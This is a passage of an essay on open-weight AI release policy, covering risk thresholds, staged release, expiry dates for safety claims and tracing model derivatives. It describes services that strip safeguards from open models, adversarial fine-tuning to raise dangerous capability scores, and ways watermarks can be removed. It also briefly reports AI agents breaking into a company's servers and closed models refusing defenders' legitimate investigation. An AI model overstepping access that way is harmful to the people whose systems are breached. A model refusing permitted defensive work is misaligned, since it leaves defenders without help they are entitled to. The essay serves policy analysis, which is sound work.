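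Inkling may be a real case where the two pass marks give different results. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, and Zhang cites an estimate that open models lag behind closed ones by six months to a year. If the same lag applies to biology, open models reached a similar level between January and July 2026, so Inkling could have been above an absolute threshold like OpenAI's and still have passed a marginal test. Thinking Machines published no absolute threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether Inkling would have met one.

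### A ceiling, stages and the needs of defenders

An absolute ceiling is the most direct answer to the problem of successive releases. If the new model's score plus the margin must stay below 60, the third release fails at 63, although its tested maximum is only 57. A marginal test with a fixed baseline is also an absolute test. If developers had to compare every model with the original 45, the limit would be 55, and the second release would fail because its increase, including the margin, would be 14.

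The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers use both fixed historical standards and marginal comparisons. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds them inconsistent about whether the baseline is the world before modern AI or the most dangerous model now available. A developer who writes only "marginal risk" could therefore mean either a fixed limit or one that rises with every release.

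Tse and colleagues want open models to have lower capability thresholds than closed ones, because safeguards outside the model no longer apply once the weights are released. They would also let the threshold depend on how well society can withstand the harm. This makes sense for dangers such as software attacks, where better defences can make the same capability less harmful. But it also gives developers a convenient reason to raise the threshold, so they should have to point to specific defences already in use.

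A ceiling binds only the developers who accept it. If a rival publishes a model that scores 65, a company that keeps to a limit of 60 gives up the benefits of its own release and prevents little harm. Critics of marginal risk cannot fully answer this objection without a rule that covers every developer.

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, so a developer can release the model in stages. It can first let selected people use the model on its servers, then let customers fine-tune it there, and publish the weights last. For GLM-5.3, Z.AI gave access first to vetted security partners, then to more users, and published the weights once its evaluations were complete. Staged release gives defenders time to repair weaknesses, and the developer can still stop before publishing the weights if it finds something alarming.

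Releasing a model in stages also helps the evaluator, who can see how customers fine-tune the hosted model and copy their best methods. Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer at this stage would usually leave fine-tuning unrestricted to see realistic misuse, and that malicious customers would then have little reason to disguise their data. This seems too optimistic, because an attacker who expects to download the weights in two months has good reason to wait. Seeing little misuse while the model is hosted is therefore weak evidence about what will happen once the weights are public.

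Releasing a model in stages no longer offers protection once the weights are public. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that offers versions of models such as GLM-5.3 with their safeguards removed, through a web browser. Customers don't need the hardware to run the model or the skill to modify it. The company says it wants to help defenders imitate attackers, but it had not yet introduced robust identity checks when the article was published.

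Some defenders need models that will not refuse them. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate with advanced closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. According to CBS News, the company turned to open-weight models instead. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July 2026 letter that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that governments should not prohibit open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder.

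Hosted models with fewer restrictions for vetted defenders could meet some of this need, but an organisation would have to obtain access before an attack began. The argument is strongest for cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find and repair a flaw. A model that helps design a pathogen does not give hospitals a comparable way to repair the damage. Even in cybersecurity, Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, and cites early expert polling that suggests attackers may have the advantage in the short term.

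These disagreements are partly about the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that powerful open models should be allowed by default and restricted only on confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Under that rule, a weak evaluation favours release, because a developer that searches badly finds no evidence of danger. If developers instead had to prove that no derivative could ever be dangerous, they could never release anything. Requiring a dated claim about what adapted versions could do within a stated budget avoids both problems, provided that someone checks the developer's search.

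### Setting an expiry date

A developer can estimate how long a claim should last from the gap between the model's score and the threshold. Let v be the number of points that better methods, data and cheaper computing add each month to the best score an attacker could reach. The claim should expire after no more than

(T − S′ − m) / v

months. With a tested maximum of 48, a margin of 6 and a threshold of 60, there are 6 points to spare. If v is half a point, the claim can last a year. If v is one point, it can last six months.

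The developer can measure v by repeatedly attacking an older open model. The original model's weights never change, so any lasting rise in its best score comes from better attacks. For example, if gpt-oss's best score on the same unpublished test rose by 6 points in a year, v would be half a point a month. The evaluator should also attack a newer model in the same way, because some models improve more with fine-tuning than others. Attacks can improve suddenly, for instance when someone publishes a useful dataset, so the developer should choose a date well before the one the formula gives.

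As written, the Heron-1 claim lasts nine months after release. If Heron-1 scored 48, its margin of 8 would leave 4 points to spare. In the earlier example of training on a stronger model's answers, a year's progress in the stronger model alone added about 6 points, or half a point a month. At that rate, the claim should last at most eight months.

A date alone is not enough, since events can make the claim obsolete sooner. Tse and colleagues recommend testing again when the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release change. The developer makes most of these changes itself. If the weights are published, it also has to watch for outside changes, including stronger models, leaked data and new attacks that work on similar models.

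Over time, the absolute claim becomes less reliable, while the marginal claim usually becomes easier to support. Improved attacks raise the released model's true maximum, so it may no longer stay below a fixed threshold. Meanwhile, other developers usually release stronger models, so the old one adds less to what people can already obtain. After two years, a developer may be able to say truthfully that its model makes little difference, but this is not very reassuring if the reason is that anyone can now download a more dangerous model.

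### What a developer can do after the claim expires

When a claim expires, the model may still be safe, but nobody has current evidence that it is. The developer should first repeat the attack with the latest methods and with training data from the strongest models available. If the result is still low enough, the developer can publish a new claim with a new date. It should set aside money for repeating the attack before release, while it still has a commercial reason to spend the money.

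If the model now exceeds the threshold, the developer can stop distributing the weights and offer a safer replacement. This would reduce casual use, but people who want the dangerous version will keep their copies. Even well-meaning users may not switch. Tse and colleagues note that updates to an open model work only if the people who built on it choose to adopt them.

The developer can also ask the websites that distribute models to remove the most dangerous derivatives, and ask hosting companies to check who is using the models they run for customers. This works better for large models. Few people own the hardware to run Inkling, so many would depend on a hosting company, whereas Inkling-Small runs on a single B300. A hosting company whose business is selling unrestricted models is unlikely to cooperate.

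Developers can trace derivatives of their models only to a limited extent. According to Casper and colleagues, testing whether two particular models were trained independently takes little computation, so a developer can check whether a suspicious model came from its own. Mapping a whole site such as Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons. Developers can hide identifying marks in the weights, but common changes such as fine-tuning, compression and merging can make the marks undetectable. None of these methods can find a copy kept on a private computer.

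Warning people may therefore do more good than trying to control the model. A developer that finds a new cyber capability can warn the maintainers of the affected software, and one that finds a biological capability can warn governments and the companies that make DNA to order, so that the companies can tighten their checks on customers. The developer should give them time to act before it publishes details of the attack.

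The developer can also use the result to correct its next claim. Suppose it measured a maximum score of 48 at release and added a margin of 8, but a year later a new attack raised the same model's score to 61, 13 points above the measured maximum. A one-year claim about the next model should then add at least 13 points to that model's measured maximum, to cover missed attacks and later progress together. If the total is 60 or more, the developer should keep the new weights on its own servers.
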